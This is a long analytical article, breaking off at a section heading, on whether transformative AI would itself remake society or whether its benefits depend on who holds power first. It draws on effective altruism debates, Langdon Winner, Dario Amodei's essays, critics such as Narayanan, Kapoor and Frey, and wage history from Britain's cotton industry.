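# Transformative AI as systemic change, and whether its benefits depend on who holds power first

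## What the question means and where it comes from

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term classifies AI by its consequences, so a system could qualify without thinking like a person or matching people at every task. Some who take the prospect seriously hold that AI this capable would itself bring the main social change, or at least that its development should not wait for political reform. Others hold that a powerful technology serves whoever already has power when it arrives, so ownership or government must change first if most people are to benefit. Versions of this disagreement go back at least to the machines of the first factories, and its current form was shaped considerably by a 2015 argument about charity.

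### What would count as systemic change

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described AI that precipitates a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and then gave three more concrete ways to meet that bar:

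- AI systems could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing some other technology, which then drives the transition.
- They could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
- An AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the transition directly.

The last route is easy to overlook. A government that used AI to watch everyone constantly might transform society on the required scale while making most people worse off.

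Muehlhauser wrote *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* because readers tended to imagine something much smaller than Open Philanthropy had in mind. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and the share of people living in a democracy. These measures changed far more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. Only the last measure concerns who rules, and none concerns who owns what. A society could therefore be transformed by most of these measures while keeping the same owners and government.

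Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that comparing transformative AI to the industrial revolution leaves unclear what would count as a radical change to welfare, wealth or power. Economists who later took up the term gave more attention to distribution. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports the definition in a December 2025 volume of the Digitalist Papers, an essay series on AI's possible futures. Its editors expect a change on the scale of the industrial revolution "but on a much shorter timescale", and they warn that it might radically alter the distribution of wealth and power. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, list income distribution and decision-making power as separate problems, which seems right, since people can gain income without gaining any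 say in decisions.

Power here means the ability to get decisions made and carried out, even against other people's wishes. Incumbents are the people and organisations that hold power when a technology arrives. Power concentration is a shift of important decisions to fewer people, and lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse.

"Systemic change" can mean any large and lasting change in how a society works. It can also mean, more narrowly, a change in who owns things, who governs and by what rules, so better outcomes under the same arrangement would not count. People often switch between the two meanings.

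Suppose a company's AI system designs a pill that cures malaria and costs a few pence to make. The company sells it cheaply, and within ten years the disease is gone. Children who would have died grow up, parents lose fewer working days to fever, and people farm land that their grandparents avoided. This is systemic change in the broad sense but not in the narrow sense, because the same shareholders own the company and the same ministers license its products. The patients had no say over the price and would have had no remedy if the company had set it a thousand times higher.

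Some of the disagreement about AI is only this difference in wording. Someone who emphasizes the cure and someone who emphasizes that the company still has the same shareholders may agree on every fact. But people also disagree about whether the same owners would sell the pill cheaply, and whether they would keep doing so once they no longer had a reason to.

### The argument over effective altruism

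Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, typically by comparing the measured effects of different ways of using them. One of its founders, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, explained its ideas in his 2015 book *Doing Good Better*. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed the book in the London Review of Books that September.

Much of her review concerns effective altruists' method of asking what one more pound or one more career would add, given what everyone else is likely to do anyway. MacAskill had used this reasoning to advise an Oxford student on whether to enter electoral politics. He put the odds of such a student becoming a member of parliament at one in thirty, estimated the resources an average member controls, and arrived at an expected value of £8 million, enough to justify the attempt. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*,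 Srinivasan asked what the same calculation would look like for an anti-capitalist revolutionary, which would require assigning a value and a probability to an unrecognisably different world.

She objected that the movement leaves the sources of misery alone. MacAskill's book does not address trade and finance, debt, imperialism or the exploitation of labour, and effective altruists, she wrote, do not "try to understand how power works, except to better align itself with it". She was already citing AI as evidence. That summer, a conference of the movement at Google's headquarters had spent much of its time on the danger that AI might destroy humanity, and technology billionaires were paying for research on such risks. Effective altruists had begun by calculating the benefits of mosquito nets and had ended up recommending more money for computer research. She thought it was no accident that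 Silicon Valley liked this conclusion.

In the same review, Srinivasan conceded that nothing in effective altruism's principles commits it to capitalism. Effective altruists could even support anti-capitalist revolution if they concluded that it would do the most good. So she objects to the movement's habits and calculations rather than its stated goal.

The movement had published a reply before her review appeared. Robert Wiblin worked at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill helped to set up. In *Effective altruists love systemic change*, Wiblin (2015) wrote that the most widespread accusation against the movement was that it opposed systemic change, and he called this accusation "bizarre on its face". He argued that effective altruists favour systemic change wherever it does the most good. On this reasoning, if a changed system would be worth V and an effort raises the chance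 of getting it by P, the effort is worth V × P, and people should make it when V × P is greater than the value of their next best option.

The formula is sound, but it helps little when the probabilities are uncertain. Take a reform worth £10 billion and a campaign that costs £1 million. If the campaign raises the reform's chances by one in a thousand, it yields an expected £10 million, ten times its cost. If it raises them by one in a million, it yields £10,000, and the donors would have done more good by buying mosquito nets. For most political causes, nobody can say which of these figures is nearer the truth. Srinivasan had made much the same point, that the less certain the numbers are, the less the calculation adds to ordinary judgement.

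Later criticism therefore focused on the method. *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* (2019), an article in the journal Utilitas that treats "systemic" and "institutional" change as the same thing, identifies two working assumptions. One is diminishing returns, meaning that each further pound given to a cause does less than the one before. The other is that the easy gains in a field go first, which favours causes that few people have worked on. Both assumptions fit the distribution of medicine fairly well, but they fit a campaign for a new law badly, because the campaign may achieve nothing until it wins the last vote it needs.

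The philosopher Alice Crary goes further in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. She argues that openness to systemic change in principle does not rescue the movement, because people who measure well-being from an abstract, universal standpoint cannot recognise structural injustice at all. They would need to know the history and function of the social mechanisms that reproduce it. Her claim seems too strong, since an analyst can study the history first and estimate afterwards. Her argument counts more against uninformed estimates than against estimating itself. Still, people using a method that favours what is easy to measure will tend to overlook changes in ownership and rule. The critics have seldom shown that a particular political programme would do more good than the nets.

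In a 2025 memo on what the movement should do as advanced AI approaches, MacAskill himself called for work on human power concentration, alongside other neglected problems. This was a shift, because much of the movement's earlier work on AI concerned alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Even a perfectly aligned system could serve a dictator. The memo addresses part of Srinivasan's complaint, but it focuses on how AI might change the distribution of power, whereas she objected to the existing one.

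### Technologies that settle politics and technologies that require it

Whether a change of owners would help depends partly on the technology. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished two ways a technology can be political. Some technologies settle a political issue through their design or arrangement, and a different design or arrangement would have settled it differently. Others require a certain political order, or at least fit one much better than another.

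Winner's example of the first kind was a mechanical tomato harvester. Leach (2026) retells the story in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picked tomatoes quickly and with little labour, at a price that suited large farms. An estimated 32,000 jobs disappeared. A farm workers' organisation sued university officials for spending tax money to benefit a few private interests, and many people dismissed the machine's opponents as enemies of progress. Winner added that the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. He did not think anyone had plotted this. But growing tomatoes does not require large farms, and a publicly funded university could have worked on a cheaper machine.

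Winner's example of the second kind was the atomic bomb. Any state that keeps such weapons needs a strict, centralised chain of command over them, whether its economy is capitalist or socialist. Winner distinguished the claim that a technology requires a certain form of control from the claim that it is only compatible with one. Advocates of solar power, for example, argued that it suits small-scale, local control, but a large utility can own solar panels too.

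The distinction challenges simple versions of both views about AI. If AI resembles the harvester, reformers can redirect it by changing who funds it and what the funders ask for. But if it resembles the bomb, changing who owns it replaces the people at the top without removing the hierarchy.

The evidence so far points both ways. Leach describes large general-purpose models as dependent on a few companies that control enormous amounts of data, computing infrastructure and energy, which makes the models sound like the bomb. But she attributes the pursuit of such models to choices by powerful people at those companies, which makes the models like the harvester. Economic theory is also divided. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2025) summarises an argument by Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig that AI could gather and process the local knowledge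 that has always given markets an advantage. Central planning might then outperform markets for the first time, and control of AI would become the main question of political economy. In another chapter of the same volume, large firms lose some of their traditional advantages once any start-up can hire expert-level AI. The contributors were asked to assume the technology, so their models show what could follow from it but not how likely those outcomes are.

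Winner also argued that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, because equipment, investment and habit later fix the early choices in place. It therefore matters who takes part early in AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that determine how AI is built and used. Leach examined six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings, and found that participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. The witness list shows that incumbents helped define the problem while the choices were still open, but not that senators did what the companies wanted, since senators can hear from a company and then regulate it.

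### Three positions

The technology-first view, whose fuller form rests on a forecast of what AI could do for health and income, runs as follows.

1. The largest lasting improvements in how people live have come from new technology more than from changes of ruler or owner.
2. Transformative AI would be a technology of that size.
3. Gains of that size reach most people even under existing arrangements, because prices fall, rivals copy and governments tax.
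4. Political reform is slow and may fail, and people who could have benefited suffer or die in the meantime.
5. So AI progress would bring the main social change, and it should not wait for reform.

Most of the risk is in the third premise, because prices won't fall without competition, and a government has to be able and willing to collect taxes.

The power-first view starts with who holds control. Chile tested this view in the early 1970s with Project Cybersyn, which used computers after a change of government and ownership.

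1. Those who control a technology decide what it does and who receives the gains.
2. A small number of governments and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, control advanced AI.
3. Incumbents share gains mainly when they need something from other people, such as work, taxes, votes or military service.
4. Transformative AI would reduce that need.
5. Once the need has gone, those without power have little left to bargain with, and the arrangement may lock in.
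6. So AI will benefit most people only if ownership or political control changes beforehand.

The fourth premise has some support from theory. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Pascual Restrepo in which the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital or land) approaches zero in the long run, even though people still do some work. But the conclusion also assumes that reformers can win in the time available and that the new holders of power will share more than the old ones did, and the premises establish neither.

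A third position holds that technology and power shape each other.

1. Existing power influences which technologies people build, and in what form.
2. A technology in use changes what the powerful need from others, and so changes who can bargain.
3. Early choices harden, but they rarely settle everything at once.
4. So neither order is right in general, and the result depends on who can still bargain while the choices remain open.

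This is the most plausible of the three at first glance, but it can easily be empty, because almost any history fits the claim that two things influenced each other. To be worth holding, it has to predict when gains will spread and when they will not. It also does not directly settle whether governance or technical progress should come first, a dispute that the attempts to slow AI in 2026 have made practical.

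### Three questions for every case

To tell whether a technology changed the distribution of power or left it unchanged, we need to know which people and organisations held power before it arrived, what they could decide, and whose objections they could override. If ordinary people gained a great deal while the same incumbents stayed in charge, that counts against the view that the benefits depend on who holds power first.

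A new technology can change what the powerful need from other people. A machine can make workers more valuable to an employer or make them unnecessary, and a new source of revenue can free a government from relying on its citizens' taxes. On the power-first view, incumbents share the benefits because they need other people. If they kept sharing after that need ended, something else was the cause, perhaps law, competition or conviction.

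When the gains spread matters as much as whether they did, because a benefit that arrives sixty years late doesn't reach the people who bore the hardship. If wages or health improved soon after the technology came into use, with no reform in between, that supports the technology-first view. If they improved only after workers won the vote or a government changed the rules of ownership, the obvious explanation is that the gains depended on the reform, though the two may share a cause or be unrelated.

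## A forecast that AI itself would remake society

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier AI developer Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how the world might look if everything goes right with AI. It is the fullest statement of the technology-first view by someone building the technology. Amodei usually writes about the risks, partly because, he says, AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI. That suspicion is fair, since he stands to gain if people believe him, so his forecast should be judged on its reasoning.

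### Powerful AI and its limits

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do whatever a person working remotely can do, such as write software, order materials or direct an experiment. It can work alone on a task for weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would easily qualify as transformative AI under Karnofsky's definition. Amodei thought it might arrive as early as 2026, but the essay doesn't depend on the date. He assumes the system exists and asks what would happen over the following five to ten years.

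Economists use the phrase "marginal returns" for what a little more labour or capital would add to output. The answer depends on what else is scarce: an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence. How much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He thinks several things would hold back even a country of geniuses:

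- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, trials on people take years, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and smarter physicists would face the same shortage.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even enormous computing power predicts them only slightly further ahead.
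- Laws, habits and governments constrain what anyone can do, however good the idea.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how densely engineers can pack transistors onto a chip.

Except for physical laws, these limits may loosen with time. For instance, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals. So he expects the other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, until it gradually finds ways around them.

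Suppose a treatment takes ten years to develop, two of which go on experiments that nobody can hurry. If AI does the other eight years of work a hundred times faster, the treatment takes 2 + 8/100 = 2.08 years. That is nearly five times faster than before, and no amount of extra intelligence could make it more than five times faster. But a thousand such projects could still run side by side. This explains why, in the essay, Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, yet very much doubts that anyone could get a hundred years of progress in one.

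### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in ten

Amodei trained in biology, and his forecast for it is his most confident. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in the field. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a method of editing the genes of living organisms. He believes that if there were many more talented researchers, the rate of such discoveries could rise tenfold or more. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR as a natural feature of bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. The successful projects were often small and seemed unpromising, so a lack of money was probably not the obstacle. Since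 most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI systems could pursue many at once.

He concludes that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. By the end of that period he expects treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a reduction of 95% or more in cancer, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most mental illness, and perhaps a lifespan of 150 years. He says he used no rigorous method to draw up the list.

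The argument is reasonable, but its evidence comes from successes. The examples leave out equally gifted biologists who may have spent whole careers on questions that the available data could not answer. Researchers may also have spent some of CRISPR's 25-year delay waiting for data, such as viral genomes to compare with the bacterial sequences. If so, more intelligence would have shortened the delay by less than he supposes.

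Regulators are another source of delay. In 2024 Amodei argued that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Very effective drugs go faster, and regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months. He was more worried by June 2026, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that American or European approval typically takes seven to eight years. He expects AI to overload the system unless it changes. At that pace, a drug that AI designed three years after powerful AI arrived would reach patients in the tenth or eleventh year, at or beyond the end of his forecast. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and trial stages.

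So even the benefit that relies least on politics needs some institutional reform, though existing governments could carry out that reform without any change of ownership. If his biology forecast comes true, it will be an enormous systemic change in the broad sense, but not necessarily in the narrow sense.

### The benefits that depend on institutions

Amodei is less sure that cures will reach everyone than that AI will help invent them. He is still fairly hopeful about health in poor countries, where he guesses that perhaps half of the AI-driven benefits could arrive within five to ten years. Vaccination campaigns eliminated smallpox, and some new technologies need little local organisation. For example, a single-dose malaria vaccine is much easier to deliver than a treatment for every infection.

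Economic growth is harder, because corruption and weak institutions hold it back and intelligence does not remove them. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. The five-year figure looks like a slip. If income started at his estimate of about $2,000 per person and population stayed constant, 20% growth would raise it to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and only the second amount is near China's level. He does not claim that any of this would happen by default.

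Within rich countries, he expects competition to lower prices, as it did for mobile phones. He also expects citizens to demand access to life-saving treatments from governments that can provide it, though he adds that such demands may fail. These expectations express the third premise of the technology-first view, that large gains reach most people under existing arrangements.

He drops the claim entirely when he turns to democracy, where he sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace". Better surveillance and propaganda would help autocrats, and both sides in a conflict can use AI. He proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead in powerful AI by securing its supply of chips and blocking its rivals' access to them. The coalition would then combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support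 it. He thinks AI might favour democracy everywhere, but only under those conditions. He reasons that uncensored information and AI advisers could help dissidents, and that healthier, better-educated people tend to support authoritarian leaders less.

This part of the forecast is closer to the power-first view than to the technology-first one, because the outcome depends on who holds the most powerful AI when it arrives. But Amodei wants existing democracies and their companies to hold it, and he isn't asking for ownership or government to change within those countries. Citizens of a country outside the coalition might reasonably doubt that the coalition's leaders would keep sharing the benefits once they had no rival.

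The essay has least to offer on work. In the short run, Amodei expects people to keep their jobs through comparative advantage. Even if AI were better at everything, its time would be worth more on some tasks than on others, leaving people the tasks where they are least far behind. In the long run, he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that comparative advantage no longer protects anyone. The present economic system would then stop making sense, and society would need a new one. He mentions a universal basic income and an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people, but doesn't settle on either. The essay doesn't say who would own the AI systems, a question at the centre of systemic change in the narrow sense.

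### What he added in 2026

Amodei turned to the risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He argues that autocrats currently depend on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, and that autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would remove that check. He worries that even in a democracy, a handful of people might come to operate an army of drones. He lists AI companies among the possible culprits, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democratic governments and undemocratic countries with large datacentres.

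He makes the same argument about money. In his view, democracy ultimately rests on the economy needing the population. If people lose that leverage, the social contract may stop working, and a very small group could control government policy through wealth alone. He compares Elon Musk with John D. Rockefeller. Rockefeller's fortune peaked at about 2% of US GDP, equivalent to some $600 billion today, while Musk already had about $700 billion before most of AI's economic effects had arrived.

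These are close to the premises of the power-first view, but Amodei does not draw its conclusion. He proposes introducing progressive taxes, legal limits on government use of AI, and more philanthropy while companies keep building the technology. He had taken comfort from comparative advantage but also doubts that argument, because if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs might make trading with them not worthwhile. His reassuring baseline is that farm machinery raised wages along with output, but he leaves out how long British cotton workers waited for similar gains.

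In June 2026 Amodei went further and called for binding regulation modelled on aviation safety. Independent experts would have to test the most capable models for four kinds of danger, and the government could block the release of those that failed. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would support long-term incomes for much of the workforce, paid for by taxes on the companies concerned or on capital gains. He fears an economy stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was calling on developers to slow down, but he still maintained that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In 2024 he had counted that period from the arrival of powerful AI, but he now counted it from the present, which means the cures could come between 2031 and 2036.

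Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of AI's builders and "the societies that govern it". The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks the builders have already made the most important choice by themselves. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) quotes Amodei as saying he has constantly argued for democratic control of AI, and objects that nobody voted to build machines that replace people. The objection cannot count against every new technology, since nobody voted for electric motors either, but it has more force against someone who believes AI could take away voters' leverage.

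### Whether institutions set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, dispute the speed of the whole process. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They separate inventing AI methods from three later stages, in which developers build useful products, people and firms decide to use them, and that use spreads through the economy. Methods can improve very fast while the later stages take decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work, which they could learn to do only by trying.

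They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the prediction was of little use.

Amodei accepts that laws and habits slow change, but he and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree over whether greater intelligence can speed up institutions. In January 2026 Amodei argued that slow adoption "merely buys us time". He wrote that businesses were adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that start-ups would either help slow companies adopt it or replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations have to learn from real-world experience, which a smarter model doesn't give them.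 If they are right, workers and voters would also keep their bargaining power for longer, which matters for systemic change in the narrow sense.

Figures from 2026 offer some support to both sides. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reported that the share of US firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. That would be much faster than the spread of electric motors through factories, but a firm can count as a user without changing much about how it works.

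Profits have changed less. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found in August that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Software development showed a similar gap. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code was apparently no longer the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, but it also fits Amodei's account of marginal returns, in which the gains from more intelligence shrink once something else is scarce.

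Surveys of established companies could also miss the most important returns. Amodei points to teams of a few people who have built businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. If firms like these displaced today's largest companies, ownership would change without political reform. That would be systemic change in the narrow sense, though it might leave fewer owners than before.

Scientific results offer a cleaner test of his theory, because some sciences depend on physical experiments and others, such as mathematics, do not. In October 2026 OpenAI, another frontier developer, released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, as *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Biology has moved more slowly. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped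 to discover a new enzyme system, but The New York Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported that a group in Copenhagen had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

The contrast is roughly what one would expect from Amodei's list of limits. It supports his claim that intelligence greatly speeds up some research, but it is only weak evidence that treatments will follow within ten years. These figures measure how quickly AI is producing systemic change in the broad sense, not who governs or who benefits. The evidence so far is compatible with either a very fast decade or a slow one.

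### Whether concentrated control slows progress

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey makes a different objection in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025). He argues that breakthroughs come from many people trying different things, and that technologies lose their productive potential when control becomes too concentrated. If he is right, the distribution of power affects both how much progress AI brings and who benefits from it.

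His evidence is mostly historical. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first man into space, then fell behind in computing, where nobody could plan which ideas would work. Its centrally directed electronics city, Zelenograd, could not match the freer experimentation in Silicon Valley. Japan prospered while success meant improving existing products, and by 1980 its car workers were 17% more productive than American ones. It stalled when the technological frontier moved to software. In the United States, antitrust authorities forced open the markets that IBM and AT&T had dominated, which let newcomers build on the personal computer and the internet.

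Frey sees the same danger in AI now. In China, the state steers credit and contracts to politically reliable companies. In the United States, a few large firms supply most of the chips and models and buy stakes in promising start-ups, while noncompete agreements keep knowledge from spreading.

The history is persuasive about central planning, but it less clearly applies to a handful of rich companies competing hard with each other. Later results have also weakened Frey's main technical evidence. He noted that language models had grown ten-thousandfold between 2019 and 2024 and still scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles, while leaner methods passed 20%. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the Anthropic model of that name scored 97.5% on the original version of the test in July 2026. Anthropic did not reach that score by scale alone,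 so Frey may still be right that new ideas matter more than size, but here a large incumbent was able to use them.

Amodei and Frey therefore fear concentration for nearly opposite reasons. Amodei thinks that growth might continue at 10 to 20% a year while a few people acquire enough wealth to break democracy, and that lost innovation would not be the concern in such a world. Frey worries that society would lose innovation. They could also disagree about regulation, since Frey warns that incumbents lobby for licensing rules that keep competitors out, and the cost of mandatory testing would fall more heavily on a small company than on Anthropic. Frey's remedies are antitrust enforcement and freer movement of workers between firms. These would change who can enter the market, and perhaps eventually who owns the leading companies, but AI would remain privately owned. Someone who wants public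 or worker ownership could accept all of Frey's history, but he does not argue for either.

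## Cotton machinery and British wages, 1770–1900

Amodei's comparison with farm machinery leaves out Britain's cotton industry, which was among the first to put machines into factories on a large scale. When the machines arrived, landowners dominated Parliament, fewer than one man in ten could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain together.

### From spinning machines to power looms

To make cotton cloth, spinners twist raw cotton into yarn and weavers turn the yarn into cloth. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine that spun many threads at once, needed only 2,000 hours in 1780, a larger version 1,000 by about 1790, and a power-assisted one 300 by about 1795.

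The design of the machines affected who could own them, as it did with Winner's tomato harvester. Families could use the jenny, a small spinning machine, at home. Later machines were expensive, and their owners put them in factories, where they could decide who used them and on what terms. Before a parliamentary committee that reported in 1780, spinners complained that the jennies belonged to the poor and the patented machines mostly to the rich.

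Many home spinners lost their work, but the cheap yarn created demand for weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and a family could start at home with a handloom and little money. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports that the number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Their weekly pay rose from 75 old pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. The weavers had no more political power than the spinners, but they prospered because merchants had more yarn than people to weave it.

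Handloom weavers' pay then fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820, according to the wage series that Acemoglu and Johnson use. Prices changed little by comparison, so real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) more than halved. A parliamentary committee later found that a weaver's weekly income could buy an average of 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat in 1797–1804, but only 103 in 1818–1825. Workers in cotton factories earned 121 pence in 1806 and 124 in 1820, so they did not gain what the weavers lost. Average pay across the industry fell from 200 pence to 108, while cotton grew from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8% thirty years later.

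Acemoglu and Johnson blame the fall in weavers' pay on the power loom, a weaving machine that owners installed in factories. The dates only partly support this. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Early in the century they were hardly faster than handlooms, though by the mid-1820s they could be seven and a half times as fast. Even at that later speed, the looms of 1813 would have done the work of only 18,000 weavers. Yet average pay in the industry had already fallen to 150 pence by 1815. People kept taking up weaving as pay fell, so overcrowding probably caused much of the early decline, and competition from power looms then kept pay from recovering.

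Weavers had few other places to work. Factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and no other industry nearby was growing fast enough to absorb the rest. Factory owners could also hire women and children, whom they paid less and found easier to control. The owners informally agreed not to hire anyone who had left another local employer, and the government did not apply its laws against such agreements to them.

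Some weavers stayed at their looms even when factories paid better. Acemoglu and Johnson draw on the historian E. P. Thompson, who described how a weaving family that entered a factory gave up working together, talking or singing as they worked, and choosing when to eat. Wage figures don't measure this loss or the conditions in the towns. In parts of Manchester, 7,095 people shared 33 privies.

### Ricardo's change of mind

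David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, had expected machinery to help workers. In 1819 he entered Parliament for a constituency that reportedly had about twelve voters, according to Cannan's *Ricardo in Parliament*. That year he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He reasoned that if stocking makers dismissed some of their workers, the owners of the money that had paid their wages would want to use it to produce something else. He expected workers to find new jobs and pay less for their stockings.

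Ricardo withdrew this opinion in 1821, in a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He imagined an employer with £20,000, who has £7,000 in buildings and tools and uses the other £13,000 to pay wages. Each year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. The employer consumes £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 left for the next year's wages.

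In Ricardo's example, a capitalist one year sets half his workers to building a machine while the other half produce necessities. The machine and the necessities are each worth £7,500. He consumes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages. His capital is still £20,000 (£7,000 + £7,500 + £5,500), and with the machine he can still make £2,000 a year, but he can now pay fewer than half as many workers. Ricardo wrote that he had been wrong to assume that when the income of owners rises, the total output that supports workers must rise too. He concluded that workers' fear of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

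He did not want the government to discourage machinery, because owners would take their capital abroad, where it would employ no British workers. He also thought that machines usually arrive gradually, and that owners would save part of their gains and eventually hire more people. Others remained more optimistic. In the same year, J. R. McCulloch first published his theory that a market economy compensates the workers whom machines displace, according to the 2019 study *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*.

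Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers probably changed Ricardo's mind. Ricardo had rejected a similar argument that the writer John Barton sent him in 1817. He then sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, which heard extensive evidence of workers unable to live on their wages. In August 1819 soldiers in Manchester violently broke up a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people demanding political reform, many of them angry about weavers' pay. The explanation is plausible, but Ricardo mentions no weavers in the chapter and credits only "further reflection".

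Ricardo's example does not fit cotton well either. His employer produces less after building the machine, but Britain's annual imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million lb in the early 1790s to 300 million lb in the early 1830s. Economists now use a different argument to explain how pay could fall while output boomed.

### Average output and the value of one more worker

An employer deciding what to pay compares the wage with what one more worker would add to sales. That added amount can fall even as average output per worker rises.

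Suppose a workshop has ten weavers who each weave 10 yards of cloth a day, and cloth sells for 3 pence a yard. Leaving aside the cost of yarn and equipment, the workshop makes 300 pence a day, or 30 pence per worker, and an eleventh weaver would add another 30. The owner now buys power looms that five people can run and that weave 300 yards a day. Other owners do the same, and the price of cloth falls to 1 penny a yard. The workshop still makes 300 pence a day, but with five workers, so average output per worker has doubled in value to 60 pence and risen sixfold in yards. But every power loom already has someone running it, so one more worker could only weave by hand and would add 10 yards, worth 10 pence.

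No employer would pay that worker more than 10 pence. The five who run the looms cannot demand much more either if any of the dismissed weavers can replace them.

The result would be different if cheap cloth led customers to buy so much more that owners needed many new loom operators, or if other trades started hiring, as weaving had when spinning machines made yarn cheap. New machinery can also create new kinds of jobs, such as maintaining a railway.

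From these episodes Acemoglu and Johnson derive two conditions for workers to share the gains:

- The technology has to raise the demand for labour, by creating new tasks or by causing enough hiring in related work.
- Workers need enough power to claim part of the gains, through political rights and collective bargaining.

The handloom boom fits the second condition poorly. Weavers' pay more than tripled between 1770 and 1805, although they had neither the vote nor a legal right to bargain together. If power means votes and unions, then workers can sometimes prosper without it. One could also count as power a weaver's ability to leave a merchant who underpaid him and work for another, but that ability came from being hard to replace, so the second condition would then add little to the first. The boom supports the power-first view's premise that incumbents share gains when they need other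 people, but not its conclusion that political control has to change beforehand.

### Engels' pause

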